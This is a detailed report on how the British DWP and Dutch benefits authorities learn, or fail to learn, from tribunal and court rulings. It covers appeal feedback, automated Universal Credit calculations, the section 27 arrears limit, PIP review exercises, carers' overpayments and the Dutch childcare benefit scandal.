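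Wider use of summary reasons began in March 2014. In November, the justice minister Shailesh Vara told MPs that the government had no plans for a formal evaluation, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2014). Sheila Gilmore, the Labour MP who had asked for one, said summary reasons had little point unless they led to better decisions and fewer appeals, and Vara replied that they already had.

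Appeals did fall, from 308,502 tribunal hearings in 2013/14 to 89,689 the year after, according to the Advisory Committee. But mandatory reconsideration had begun in October 2013, and the committee heard concerns that it was putting off people with strong cases. The two changes came so close together that only a proper evaluation could have shown whether better decisions contributed to the fall. The success rate does not support Vara's claim. Claimants won 58 per cent of ESA appeals in 2015/16, compared with the 44 per cent that Thomas reports for 2013/14, although mandatory reconsideration had also changed which cases reached the tribunal.

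By 2016 the department itself was dissatisfied with the reasons judges gave. According to the Advisory Committee, the department and the tribunal had agreed that free text would be more precise than the list, but the reasons judges wrote lacked detail even after the department asked for more. The department could not insist, because judges decide the format of a tribunal's decision, as a ministerial answer in the ME Association's *Parliamentary Question* (2013) explains.

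The committee suggested asking judges for feedback only when a decision had gone badly wrong, for instance when the tribunal awarded far more points than the official had, so that judges could write more about each case. This is a sensible use of judges' time when people make the decisions. It would work badly for software, which can take a small amount from each of many people, because no single case would look bad enough for a judge to write about.

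Policy officials analysed the reasons they received. Each year, the department sent the chamber president a report on what it had learned from them and what it had improved. This report was not public, although a judge had once reported publicly on the department. The committee recommended publishing the department's report.

Little of this reached the people who made the decisions. The officials who carried out mandatory reconsiderations told the committee that nobody routinely informed them when a tribunal overturned one of their decisions, and that they could not find out why.

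The department especially needed this information because its own checks missed wrongful refusals. In 2014/15 it checked a random sample of more than 23,000 claims for fraud and error, but it drew the sample from people receiving a benefit, which excluded anyone it had wrongly found fit for work. The committee recommended that the sample include people the department had turned down.

### Presenting officers

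The department can also send a presenting officer to argue its case and report back, but officers attended only 6 per cent of hearings in 2012/13 and 5 per cent in 2013/14. The share rose to 13 per cent in 2014/15, but only because the total number of hearings fell sharply. Officers attended 3,401 fewer hearings that year than the year before.

The department later recruited about 150 officers for PIP and ESA hearings. It planned to send them to half of all PIP hearings, according to a post by Stuart, an editor at the welfare rights forum rightsnet. The latest attendance figures, from a minister's answer in DWP's *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal* (2025), are well below that.

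| Year | PIP hearings attended | ESA hearings attended |
|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 6% | 7% |
| 2021/22 | 30% | 31% |
| 2022/23 | 26% | 21% |
| 2023/24 | 30% | 23% |

The department had moved officers to other work during the pandemic, which explains the first row. It counted hearings with blank records as unattended, so the true attendance figures may be somewhat higher.

An officer who listens to a judge questioning a claimant can learn things that a drop-down list would not record. The officer might hear the woman with depression, for example, say that the assessor never asked whether she went out. But the cases officers see are not typical. DWP said in a written answer that officers mainly attend when a judge orders it, or when the official preparing the department's response to the appeal asks for help with a complex area of law. Cases with routine mistakes are less likely to meet either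 condition. Officers also represent the department at the hearing, so they have to report on the weaknesses of a decision they have just defended.

What the officers learn goes to decision makers and to the contractors that assess claimants' health. In another answer, DWP said that officers would note the tribunal's comments on an assessment, especially adverse ones, and pass them to the contractor "where it is appropriate". It did not say who decides when this is appropriate, or whether anyone checks that the contractor has changed anything.

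### The dispute over decision notices

In July 2019 the courts and tribunals service was starting a project to read a sample of benefit rulings and share any common themes with the department, according to a rightsnet post on the *Latest Administrative Justice Council minutes*. Two years later, the department still said it could not learn much from the tribunal's notices.

The department told a working party that the tribunals' notices often contained too little information to explain why an appeal had succeeded, and that it therefore could not collect meaningful feedback from them. The working party was set up by JUSTICE, a law reform organisation, and the Administrative Justice Council, which oversees and advises on the British system of complaints and appeals.

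The reviewers disagreed. In PIP and fitness-for-work cases, officials award points for how far a person's condition limits activities such as washing or getting about. When a tribunal allows one of these appeals, its notice gives the points it awarded for each activity. The department already has the original scores and knows the claimant's condition and who carried out the assessment. It could combine this information to find out which activities tribunals most often rescored, which conditions assessors tended to underrate, and which contractors' or assessors' cases it lost most often. The reviewers added that the department was already compiling the primary reasons for successful PIP appeals, and they saw no reason why it could not do the same for other benefits.

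For benefits that use points, the reviewers had the better argument. Like the oral evidence category, the scores do not explain why an assessor and a tribunal disagreed, but they do show which decisions to examine. If tribunals kept raising one contractor's scores for washing, an official could open 50 of those files and find out whether the assessors were asking the wrong question. The department would need to adjust for some assessors seeing harder cases, but it also had the data to do that.

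The reviewers recommended that the department urgently analyse the notices, collect the reasons for every successful appeal, and use the results to fix recurring problems. They accepted that this would take time and money, but expected it to save more in later appeals. They were surprised that the department could not extract the information automatically, since it was already spending about £8 million a year on automating routine work. They suggested that the courts service might help by supplying the notices in a searchable format.

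Like the Australian agencies' study of rulings, even a complete analysis of the notices would leave out conceded cases. The department changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing in about 13 per cent of PIP appeals between 2013 and 2020.

It is unclear whether the department adopted the recommendation or what it now does with the reasons for its losses. The 2025 answer to Parliament shows how often the department's officers went to hearings, but not what they reported back or what the department changed as a result. There is therefore no good basis for saying that feedback has improved decisions since 2021 or that the department has ignored it.

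### What reaches the software

The department told the reviewers that it does not make automated decisions. It uses automation for steps in processing a claim that follow fixed rules, and had built 50 such automations by 2021. It said that the decision itself still belonged to the Secretary of State. However, section 2 of the 1998 Act, headed "Use of computers" in vLex's *Social Security Act 1998*, allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions.

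The department's description is also narrower than the ordinary meaning of an automated decision. Software calculates each month's award of Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, using earnings that employers have reported to the tax authority. A coded rule therefore determines how much the person receives, whatever the department calls it. The reviewers also knew of automation in pension claims, but found very little public information about what the other automations did.

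A claimant who thinks the earnings figure is wrong cannot appeal immediately, because a change to an award caused by new earnings data is not legally a decision. The claimant must first dispute the figure and ask for a decision, then request mandatory reconsideration, and only then appeal. The department's guidance suggested that claimants should not raise a dispute if the earnings figure was correct, although the regulations gave them a right to a decision anyway. That guidance could stop claimants from taking the first step when the employer had reported the right amount but the software had counted it in the wrong month.

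If such a case did reach a judge, the feedback methods would be poorly suited to reporting it. The 2012 list had no option for a calculation or data error, so a judge would probably have had to choose "decision maker misapplied the law" or "different conclusion on substantially the same facts", neither of which would have indicated a software problem. The points in a decision notice would not help either, because earnings calculations don't use points. Presenting officers might notice the problem, but the department could not tell Parliament how often they attended Universal Credit hearings because its data were not robust enough.

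In the pilot, judges blamed a misapplied law in 36 of the 748 appeals about benefits unrelated to disability for which they gave a reason, or about 5 per cent. For disability-related benefits, the figure was 0.3 per cent. The numbers are small, judges gave no reason in more than half of the non-disability cases, and the pilot took place before Universal Credit started. Still, appeals about money and work rules, which software applies most easily, may reveal more legal errors than appeals about health.

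The department's accounts of tribunal feedback mention decision makers, policy officials and assessment contractors, but not the teams that maintain the software. The feedback may still reach those teams by a route that the department's answers to Parliament leave out. Universal Credit's developers do revise the system in response to user feedback, but there is no evidence that this feedback includes tribunal decisions.

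There is some evidence that tribunal decisions do not update the department's automated systems. When a tribunal allows an appeal about a health assessment, it often recommends that the department wait a certain number of years before reassessing the person. People who gave evidence to JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council said that the department's system sent out reassessment notices automatically, without taking this recommendation into account. They said that nobody at the department checked the notices until the last minute, after claimants had spent weeks or months worrying about another assessment. The two organisations wanted the system to update itself after each tribunal decision. That would only require entering a date in one person's record, which is much simpler than passing on the reason a calculation was wrong.

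## What the British department does after a ruling that binds it

When an Upper Tribunal or court ruling binds the Department for Work and Pensions, other claimants' benefits do not change automatically. The department's legal guidance team in Leeds has to tell staff how to apply the ruling, and someone has to find the claimants whose cases were wrongly decided earlier. An Act of Parliament limits how much those claimants can get back.

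### Holding back similar cases

While a test case is pending, section 25 of the *Social Security Act 1998* lets the department postpone decisions that the result could affect. Section 26 lets it require a tribunal either to send an appeal back, or to choose between waiting for the test case and deciding the appeal as if the test case had gone as badly as possible for the claimant. Deciding the appeal this way can still get the claimant any money that does not depend on the disputed point.

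The department can start holding cases back before it appeals if the deadline has not passed and it certifies in writing that it is considering an appeal. DWP's *Chapter A6*, a guide for decision makers, tells staff to wait for instructions from Leeds after the court rules, even if claimants ask for an immediate decision.

Holding cases back suits an automated system that raises debts, because the agency stops producing demands it may have to cancel. It is much harder on people waiting for their first payment. After losing a Court of Appeal case about EU citizens with temporary residence status, the department held back similar Universal Credit claims until the Supreme Court ruled in December 2021. *Right to reside*, an article by Owen Stevens for the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that brings test cases, reports that these claimants had no right of appeal against the delay.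 Staff could make an exception for hardship. Some claimants had another argument for getting the benefit, which the department had not accepted, and Stevens advised them to ask for a refusal because they could appeal against it.

The department does not have to use these powers. In 2022 it lost an Upper Tribunal case about claiming Universal Credit for a past period and asked for permission to appeal. DWP's *ADM Memo 03/23* (2023) told staff to follow the ruling in the meantime and not to hold cases back. Australia's Department of Social Services could have done the same after FTXB.

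### How section 27 limits arrears

Section 27 of the 1998 Act, headed *Restrictions on entitlement to benefit in certain cases of error*, applies when the Upper Tribunal or a court finds that the department's original decision was wrong in law. When the department later decides other people's cases, it must follow the ruling for the period from the date of the ruling. For any earlier period, it must treat its original decision as right. The same limit applies when a court strikes down a regulation. Welfare rights advisers call section 27 the "anti-test case rule".

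DWP's *PIP (Daily Living) & ESA (New Style)* (2026), a memo to decision makers, covers an Upper Tribunal ruling of 5 December 2024. The department used to refuse the daily living part of PIP to some people who received a pension from an EU country, on the ground that the other country was responsible for such benefits. The tribunal ruled that responsibility normally lay with the country where the person lived. In the memo's fictional example, Susanna, a Polish national, had received PIP since 2020, but in 2023 an official decided that she was not entitled to it because of her pension. When she asks the department to reconsider after the ruling, it can restore her benefit from the date of the ruling but no earlier.

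Suppose the official stopped Susanna's payments of £70 a week on 1 June 2023. By the date of the ruling she had missed 79 weeks of payments, or £5,530. She never gets that money, although the department now accepts that it misunderstood the law. If an official had wrongly refused a new claim the day after the ruling, the department could have corrected the decision from the start.

Susanna would have lost less money in Northern Ireland, which has an equivalent rule. A Social Security Commissioner there decided the same legal point earlier, on 27 September 2023, as the Department for Communities' *ADM Memo 5/26* (2026) explains. With the same dates and payments, she would have lost £1,180 there, £4,350 less than in Britain, entirely because the Northern Irish ruling came first. Both departments were slow to tell their staff. The British memo came out 16 months after the ruling, and the Northern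 Irish one after two years and eight months.

Officials made the decisions in these examples, but section 27 applies to any decision of the Secretary of State, including one made by a computer.

Two groups escape the limit. People whose decisions the department had held back can receive their full arrears. People who had already appealed are also better placed, because the department tells its staff to ask the tribunal to take the new ruling into account. People who were refused promptly and accepted the decision lose out. *UC backdater updater*, by the charity CPAG, argues that section 27 also does not apply if the department's original decision was right and only the tribunal's was wrong.

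Section 27 gives an agency much less reason to repair its software. In the invented case of the agency that kept £39 million from people who never appealed, the main threat was a precedent that would make it repay them. Section 27 would let the agency keep almost all the money from before the ruling, so each month it delayed the ruling would save it money. Some limit on repayment is reasonable because governments have to budget and old evidence disappears. A limit of a fixed number of years would deal with both problems without rewarding delay.

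### Searching for the people affected

After some rulings, the department searches its records for other people who may have lost money, in what it calls a Legal Entitlements and Administrative Practices (LEAP) exercise. These exercises are the nearest thing in British benefits to system-wide correction, but they usually correct past decisions only back to the date of the ruling.

The department can be slow to act on a ruling. On 21 August 2020, the Upper Tribunal ruled on when deaf people need help to wash safely. According to a ministerial statement (UK Parliament, 2023), the department changed its guidance nine months later and began checking old claims in April 2022. During those nine months, it kept making decisions that it would later have to check.

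Another exercise followed a 2019 Supreme Court judgment about help with meeting other people. The department wrote to about 275,000 claimants who seemed less likely to gain, inviting them to get in touch. Only about 4,800 asked for a review, according to DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026). Many of the others may have had nothing to gain, but a letter is a weak way to find out because claimants have to recognise a legal error that the department itself had missed. Some of the reviews were also wrong. About 390 people had a review decision changed after objecting to it, and they received £2.8 million in total, or roughly £7,200 each.

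### The Personal Independence Payment rulings

The largest of these exercises followed two Upper Tribunal rulings on PIP. In MH, decided on 28 November 2016, the tribunal held that overwhelming psychological distress could count in deciding whether someone could follow the route of a journey. In RJ, decided on 9 March 2017, it held that assessors judging whether a person could do something safely had to consider how serious any harm would be, as well as how likely it was.

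In March 2017 ministers tried to undo the MH ruling, but not RJ, by amending the regulations so that psychological distress no longer counted towards most of the journey scores. The High Court quashed the amendment that December because it discriminated against people with mental health conditions. Ministers did not appeal, and announced a review of about 1.6 million claims. The Australian government reversed a legal defeat over apportionment more successfully because it had Parliament pass a statute, whereas British ministers had used regulations, which a court can strike down.

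The department did not issue new guidance on MH until June 2018, 19 months after the ruling. It then started the review, which ended in November 2022. This table shows the results, taken from DWP's *PIP administrative exercise* (2022).

| | MH | RJ |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 990,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Cases set aside because the recorded health condition made a gain unlikely | 290,000 | 330,000 |
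| Cases removed because a tribunal had already decided the claim | 180,000 | 190,000 |
| Other tribunal cases, where the department invited the claimant to ask for a review | 50,000 | 54,000 |
| Arrears payments | 4,300 | 4,100 |
| Total arrears | £22 million | £21 million |
| Reviews that claimants asked the department to reconsider | 8,300 | 8,200 |
| Decisions changed as a result | 760 | 180 |

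The department reviewed many cases against both rulings, so the columns overlap. It paid arrears in about 8,400 cases, fewer than 1 per cent of those reviewed. The payments totalled £44 million, an average of about £5,200 per case. None of the money covered the period before the rulings, although PIP had begun in April 2013.

Such a low success rate could mean that few people had lost out. The early results fit that explanation, since the department had paid arrears in only 1,000 of the first 140,000 cases (Hansard, 2018). In early 2020, the department decided to concentrate on the people most likely to gain and write to the rest. The minister said this would get money to eligible people faster (UK Parliament, 2020). This was a reasonable way to use staff if the department could identify who was most likely to gain.

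The department used the health conditions in its records to decide whose cases to review. For MH, it excluded people with no recorded psychiatric disorder, and for RJ, people with no recorded neurological disease. Around 2,000 people in each excluded group asked for a review anyway, and fewer than 100 in each gained from it. This suggests that the filter worked fairly well, but the evidence covers only people who replied.

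One claimant's case shows how the department could miss someone the rulings affected. She applied for PIP in September 2017, before the new guidance, and listed anxiety and depression among her conditions. An official gave her no points. In June 2021 the department wrote that, judging by the main health conditions on its system, the rulings did not affect her. She telephoned to disagree, and the department reviewed the claim but still refused it. She appealed, and in December 2021 a tribunal gave her 10 points for difficulty following unfamiliar routes. The department's presenting officer conceded she was entitled to them.

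The department then appealed about how long the award should last. In the Upper Tribunal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v T.R* (2025), the judge ended the award on 18 October 2018, the day before the claimant made a second claim. The department had refused that claim and a third one after issuing the new guidance, so the judge treated those refusals as separate decisions that the exercise did not cover. The claimant won about 13 months of benefit, more than seven years after first applying.

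Officials, not software, decided who received PIP, but a search for people harmed by an error written into software could miss some of them in the same way if it relied on old data.

### The Universal Credit pay-date error

Software caused the problem in the Court of Appeal case *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). Universal Credit's computer system counts the wages a claimant receives in each monthly assessment period. Employers commonly pay wages early when payday falls on a weekend or bank holiday. If a claimant's assessment period ends around payday, an early payment can put two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

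Danielle Johnson, one of four single mothers who challenged the system, earned £472 a month working at a school. At 2020 rates, she had a work allowance of £292 a month, the amount she could earn before her benefit fell. Above that, her benefit fell by 63p for each pound she earned. Over two months with one payday each, it would fall by £113.40 a month, or £226.80 in total. If both paydays fell in the same month, it would fall by £410.76 that month and not at all the next. An early payday therefore cost her £183.96, because she could not use the work allowance in a month with no recorded wages. It also made her income swing sharply from month to month.

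The High Court ruled in January 2019 that the department had misread its regulations and had to adjust the figures when wages belonged to a different month. The Court of Appeal read the regulations differently. Lady Justice Rose accepted, "with some reluctance", that they required the department to count wages when people received them, partly because the government had designed them for automatic calculation. The software was therefore applying the regulations correctly. The women still won, because the judges held that it was irrational for the department not to make an exception for them.

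Most of the department's evidence about the software concerned why it could not make such an exception. Neil Couling, the official in charge of Universal Credit, said the system had cost £1.3 billion by September 2018 and would need about another £1 billion. He thought a calculator able to change assessment periods would require a complete rebuild costing at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Debbie McMahon, the head of service design, also said the calculator would have to be "essentially rebuilt from scratch", but put the minimum cost at about £7.35 million, excluding savings lost through delay. Staff could instead correct cases by hand, but each correction would take about an hour and a half, carry a higher risk of error, and work only while the claimant stayed in the same job with the same payday.

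Lady Justice Rose did not accept that a repair was so difficult. Calendars show years in advance which paydays will fall on weekends and bank holidays. The program could detect that a claimant's payday coincided with the end of the assessment period. If two roughly equal payments then arrived around a weekend, it could move the second into the next period. This would solve most cases, though not all. She also pointed out that the department had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". Jed Meers's commentary on the case, *Fatally upsetting the computer*, takes its title from that remark.

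The judge was right to treat the estimates sceptically. Even £7.35 million was only about 0.5 per cent of what the department had already spent on the system, and in much of its evidence the department assumed a far bigger change than the women needed. Most people who appeal against a benefit decision could not have tested that evidence, but these claimants had specialist lawyers and a payroll expert who gave evidence for them.

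In a parliamentary answer, DWP said that on 20 October 2020, four months after the judgment, it had laid regulations allowing it to move a reported wage payment to a different assessment period. The assessment periods could stay the same, so the department did not need the kind of rebuild that Couling had described. It is unclear how much of this process became automatic and how much still depended on an official moving the payment.

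Finding the people already affected was harder. StreetGuide reproduces a debate in which a minister told MPs that the department knew of about 1,000 claimants who had disputed their earnings and fell within the judgment, whereas the court had referred to many thousands. The minister also said that many people with two wages in one period would lose nothing overall, because their benefit would rise the following month. That could be true of people with no work allowance, but all four women had one.

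The judgment also left the position of other claimants open to dispute. The Court of Appeal's order declared the calculation method unlawful for people paid monthly whose claim began on or around their normal payday. The Upper Tribunal (2023) later decided an appeal about the legal effect of that declaration.

### Ten years of wrong guidance on carers' earnings

Carer's Allowance goes to people who spend much of their week looking after someone. A carer who earns more than a weekly limit loses the whole allowance for that week, so her entitlement can depend on how the department treats uneven wages. Suppose the limit is £150, and a carer earns £100 one week and £180 the next. If an official assesses each week separately, she has to repay the second week's allowance. If the official averages her earnings, they come to £140 a week and she owes nothing. Averaging, which created false debts under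 Robodebt, would remove one here. But if she earned £220 in the second week, the average would be £160 and she would lose the allowance for both weeks.

Liz Sayce's *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) devotes a chapter to averaging earnings. The government published her report in November 2025 and accepted that its guidance to staff on irregular earnings had misstated the law. Staff used the faulty guidance from April 2015 until September 2025, some weeks after the date on Sayce's report. Centre for Care's *Accountability and action at last for unpaid carers with Carer's Allowance overpayments* (2026) summarises her wider finding that systemic problems, rather than carers' mistakes or fraud, caused most of the overpayments.

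It is not clear whether any tribunal ruled against the guidance during those ten years. Ministers credited the review with exposing the mistakes. Carers could have won individual appeals at the First-tier Tribunal without forcing the department to change anything. But without a record of such appeals, the guidance is not evidence that the department ignored tribunals.

The department continued to demand money after the review, and the Commons Work and Pensions Committee criticised it in a letter for basing demands on the discredited guidance. The department had told Parliament that the review was "not a substitute for legal proceedings" and did not affect its normal business. *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review*, from the campaigning advice site Benefits and Work, reports 1,400 averaging-based demands in January 2026 alone. The department could have suspended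 those demands even if it needed time to prepare a reassessment. Section 25 would not have helped unless a relevant appeal was pending, but it did not require the department to collect disputed debts.

The reassessment began on 13 April 2026, with £75 million of funding over three financial years, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament (2026). It covers overpayments between 10 April 2015 and 2 September 2025. In its *Review of Carer's Allowance overpayments* (2025), updated when the exercise started, DWP promises to contact carers itself and says they may get a refund or have their debt reduced or cancelled. The exercise excludes carers whose debts arose for other reasons, such as the department losing a report of changed earnings.

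The lack of a binding ruling may have helped carers. Section 27 applies only after the Upper Tribunal or a court has found an error. Because the department admitted this error after an independent review, it could correct decisions going back more than ten years. If a carer had won a test case in 2024 and the department had relied on section 27, other carers might still have owed most of their earlier debts.

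### Whether court challenges lead to better decisions

The department's responses to these rulings show what it changed, but not whether its decisions generally became more accurate. In *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change in Local Authority Public Services in England and Wales*, Platt, Sunkin and Calvo (2010) looked for general improvement in local authorities by comparing the number of judicial review challenges councils faced with the councils' official performance scores in later years. Increases in challenges tended to precede improvements in performance.

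This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it may appear. A council that is performing badly may attract more challenges and then improve because of inspectors, new managers or extra money. The study also measured challenges rather than defeats, and the scores covered services in general, not how often decisions were legally correct. Council staff made the decisions, so any improvement could have come from officials taking more care after being sued, which software cannot do.

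## The Dutch childcare benefit scandal and the courts' failure to signal it

The highest Dutch administrative court agreed with the agency when parents appealed against demands to repay childcare benefit, whereas British claimants could win rulings that the department had to follow. From 2011 until October 2019, the Dutch court accepted a rule that parents who could not prove part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit.

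Childcare benefit covers part of what working parents pay for childcare, depending on their income. The benefits branch of the Dutch tax authority pays it in advance and sets the final amount after the year ends. In 2019 it paid more than €3 billion to 656,000 parents, according to *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). In that report, the judicial division of the Raad van State (Council of State), the highest court for these disputes, reviewed its own rulings. Until 2009, the authority mostly paid without checking. It then began checking systematically, and some parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros covering several years at once.

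The authority used a statistical risk model to choose some of the applications it checked. The model scored each application, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The officials judged whether a parent's records were good enough, so the model did not refuse benefits by itself. But it helped determine which parents had to produce records, and the repayment rule made any check dangerous for a parent whose records had a small gap.

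The authority's risk profiles and investigations also used data on nationality and second nationality, and it kept a blacklist. None of this came to light in the appeals that reached the Council of State because parents did not complain about it, presumably because they did not know. An appeal could test whether a family had proved its costs but was unlikely to reveal why the authority had picked that family.

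### All or nothing

One family received €15,937 for 2014 and could not account for €2,174.30 of it. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they were entitled to nothing for that year and owed the full €15,937. If the authority had based the benefit on the costs they could prove, they would have kept about €13,763. For 2015 they received the same amount and could not account for €8,016, so they would have owed about half even under a proportionate rule.

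The legislation required parents to pay part of the childcare costs and to account for the money they received. It did not specify what should happen if they only partly complied. Van de Beeten and Van de Beeten (2021) attribute the all-or-nothing approach, in which the whole benefit was reclaimed, to the tax authority, which based it on the Childcare Act. The authority told judges that reclaiming only the unpaid contribution would leave parents with no financial reason to pay it, since they were unlikely to be caught. A modest penalty would have addressed this reasonable concern.

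The Council of State first accepted the rule in 2011 and 2012, in cases where parents could prove no payments or almost none. One family could account for €1,600 out of €60,000. From late 2012, the court also applied it to parents who had proved a good part of their costs. The amounts that parents had not paid or could not prove became smaller over the years, and by 2015 some parents were losing their entire benefit over part of their own contribution.

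### Rulings that told the agency to carry on

Between 2008 and 2020, the Council of State ruled on 1,591 childcare benefit appeals, about 1,000 of which concerned decisions to reduce a parent's benefit to nothing. Parents won on several other points, but they did not win on the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Unlike Robodebt's operators, who had to disregard hundreds of defeats, the Dutch authority had repeatedly won on its rule. Even if it had studied every ruling as carefully as the Ombudsman wanted Australian agencies to, it would have concluded that the rule was sound.

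Some disputes ended before a judge could rule. Parents had to file an objection with the authority first, then appeal to a district court, and only then to the Council of State. Schuurmans (2021), a law professor on the committee that oversaw the Council's review, was shocked that 21.2 per cent of district court cases were withdrawn before the hearing, and another 5.1 per cent at the hearing or later. Some parents may have withdrawn because the authority gave in, but others may have given up.

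The Rotterdam district court ruled differently. It decided that the amount a parent repaid should be proportionate to what she had failed to prove, and it wrote to the Council of State to explain why. Judges from both levels of court discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014. The Council of State then debated it internally and kept the rule. It never replied to the letter, and its later rulings did not address Rotterdam's arguments.

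In the district courts' own review, published in October 2021, most judges recalled that at first, between 2010 and 2014, they had little reason to question the authority's decisions. Parents often had no proof of payment, and some childminding agencies appeared to be committing fraud.

The arguments within the Council of State grew sharper from 2014. Some judges and staff lawyers later said that it had been hard to raise their unease about individual cases because colleagues put so much weight on consistency. The court did make some smaller corrections. In 2016, for example, it set a five-year limit on how far back the authority could reclaim money and stopped it from reclaiming benefit over rounding differences.

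From 2015 the judges also steered more cases towards settlement. About 100 ended that way, roughly a tenth of the disputes over benefits reduced to zero. The families who settled got a better result, but the court kept no record of the settlements and did not tell the district courts about them. The Raad van State now accepts that settling cases probably kept it from changing the rule. The effect on other families was much the same as in Australia, where settlements let the agency avoid a ruling, although the Dutch judges apparently encouraged settlement to spare the families in front of them.

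The judges also underestimated the harm. When they asked what a repayment demand would do to a family, the authority's representatives replied that parents could have a payment plan they could afford. They added that the authority would not collect whatever remained after 24 monthly instalments, unless the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. But the authority ignored some of the parents' other debts when it calculated what they could afford, and parents with payment plans could still face forced collection. Disputes about collection went to the civil courts, so the judges who approved the debts saw little of how they were collected.

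### Sandra Palmen's advice

The authority did lose some cases, including an important one on 8 March 2017. An anti-fraud team had investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven, in a file known as CAF 11 or "Hawaï", and the authority had abruptly stopped paying benefit to parents who used the agency. The Council of State held that the authority had acted without proper care and had broken the rules on suspending payments. The investigation began with reports from a municipal health service rather than a score from the risk model. What happened after the ruling is still relevant to automated systems, because a government agency has to learn from a defeat regardless of how it selected the people affected.

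PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), written for the finance ministry, traces what the authority did next. Managers at the benefits branch had already asked Sandra Palmen, who coordinated professional standards there, to look at the CAF 11 file. Two days after the ruling, she wrote a memo concluding that the authority had acted culpably. She advised it to compensate the parents through a settlement agreement.

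The memo reached the people who could act on it within four days. Palmen sent it to a member of the branch's management team on 13 March. A second member called it important but wanted one sentence changed. Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal and that she would have advised against it. The new version said only that the authority could or should have made a different choice. All the managers had received the memo by 14 March, when they discussed it at an away day.

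They set up two working groups. One redesigned the procedures for such investigations and finished its process charts in June 2018. The other negotiated with a lawyer who represented some of the parents. This second group rejected Palmen's settlement agreement, arguing that parents would lose their right to object or appeal, and insisted on proof of their costs before paying compensation. The lawyer wanted a single sum for all the clients and objected that demands for proof had caused many of the problems. The talks stopped in June 2017. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families that August, but a further approach to the lawyer failed, and the authority went back to handling cases one by one.

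The managers had therefore responded to the ruling, but their demand for proof did not help the parents. The authority had lost over how it stopped payments, while in other rulings the Council of State was still upholding the all-or-nothing rule. That rule made the demand so damaging, because a parent who handed over incomplete records could still end up with nothing.

### How the memo came to light

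By mid-October 2020, 24 staff at the finance ministry, the tax authority and its benefits branch had received the memo by email. PwC found no sign that the memo had left the benefits branch before June 2019, and no evidence that anyone had given it to the finance minister, the two most senior officials, or Menno Snel, the state secretary (junior minister) responsible for the authority from 2017.

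The memo was easy to lose because it had no date, addressee or author's name. The managers discussed it at an away day, so nobody filed it with their regular papers. It resurfaced on 4 June 2019, when an internal assessment found that the CAF 11 investigation had been unsound and Snel asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. Palmen sent the memo to a colleague that day, and staff mentioned it in a draft factsheet.

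The next day, an official asked a colleague not to circulate the memo or save it in the ministry's document system. The official later said this was to avoid confusing the search for earlier recipients. On 7 June, staff replaced the factsheet with one that did not mention the memo, but the draft stayed in the archive.

In August 2020, Palmen sent the memo to the official collecting documents for a parliamentary inquiry into the scandal. The official did not pass it on, because the request covered only documents that had reached the deputy director-general or someone more senior. Members of parliament then found the reference in the archived draft and asked for the memo by name. They received a redacted copy on 20 October and the full text on 4 December, more than three and a half years after Palmen wrote it.

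Two members of the lower house, Inge van Dijk and Pieter Omtzigt, examined PwC's findings on its behalf. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), they called it extraordinarily unlikely that successive inquiries had simply overlooked the memo. In 2018, auditors had searched for every document about CAF 11. The people supplying the documents included a manager who had received the memo and a member of the working group that was supposed to act on it, but neither mentioned it. Poor filing can explain why the search missed the memo, but not why people who knew about it didn't mention it.

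It is still unclear how much the most senior people knew in 2017. In an email from October 2020, one of the managers claimed that the director-general and the state secretary of the time had followed and approved the response to the memo. Nobody PwC interviewed confirmed this, and the manager refused to be interviewed.

Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents. After another internal memo appeared, lawyers told RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw that parents still did not receive the documents underlying their files, even when they asked for them.

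### The reversal of October 2019

On 23 October 2019, the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in two rulings. It now read the legislation as requiring the authority to act proportionately, both when setting the benefit and when reclaiming money. It also pointed out that parents who had lost under the old rule could ask the authority to reconsider. In Britain, by contrast, section 27 protects the department's earlier decisions.

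The rulings quickly led the finance minister to change the authority's policy and parliament to add provisions on hardship and proportionality to the law. In 2020, the Council of State dealt with only nine childcare benefit cases, six of which ended in a withdrawal. Ministers were already under pressure over CAF 11, so the rulings were not the only cause. Still, the authority had made concessions only slowly in the two years after the March 2017 ruling, and it changed its treatment of everyone once the court changed the general rule.

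### Whether the statute left room

The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the Council of State should have set the statute aside by applying general principles of good administration. Van Ettekoven (2021), president of the Council's judicial division, replied in a law journal that it was decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the highest administrative court on points of law.

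The court had a serious defence. Dutch judges may not test an Act of Parliament against the constitution, and under the prevailing doctrine they cannot apply the proportionality principle where an Act leaves no room for it. Parliament had also chosen to be strict. The Council of State's separate advisory division had warned that a benefit handled on such a scale needed a hardship clause, but the government did not add one, and the lower house rejected amendments to include it. In 2014, the house voted down a request to investigate how harsh the repayments were. If judges had softened the rule, they might have seemed to be overruling a recent political decision.

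But the statute had more than one possible meaning, and the defence depends on it having only one. The legislation did not specify what should follow from an incomplete payment. Rotterdam's judges reached proportionate results under the same provisions, and the Council of State did so itself in 2019, before parliament amended them. Most legal scholars who have since written about the question think the old reading was wrong. The court's position was stronger on the separate provision about reclaiming money, where more scholars accept the strict reading. The court also points out that scholars had not criticised the rule before October 2019.

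The defence works best for the early cases, because a parent who could not prove any payments would have had to repay everything under either reading. But it does not justify keeping the rule after 2014, when the court knew of Rotterdam's alternative and its own judges were uneasy about the results. The inquiry asked for more than the parents needed, because the court could have helped them by interpreting the statute differently, without setting it aside.

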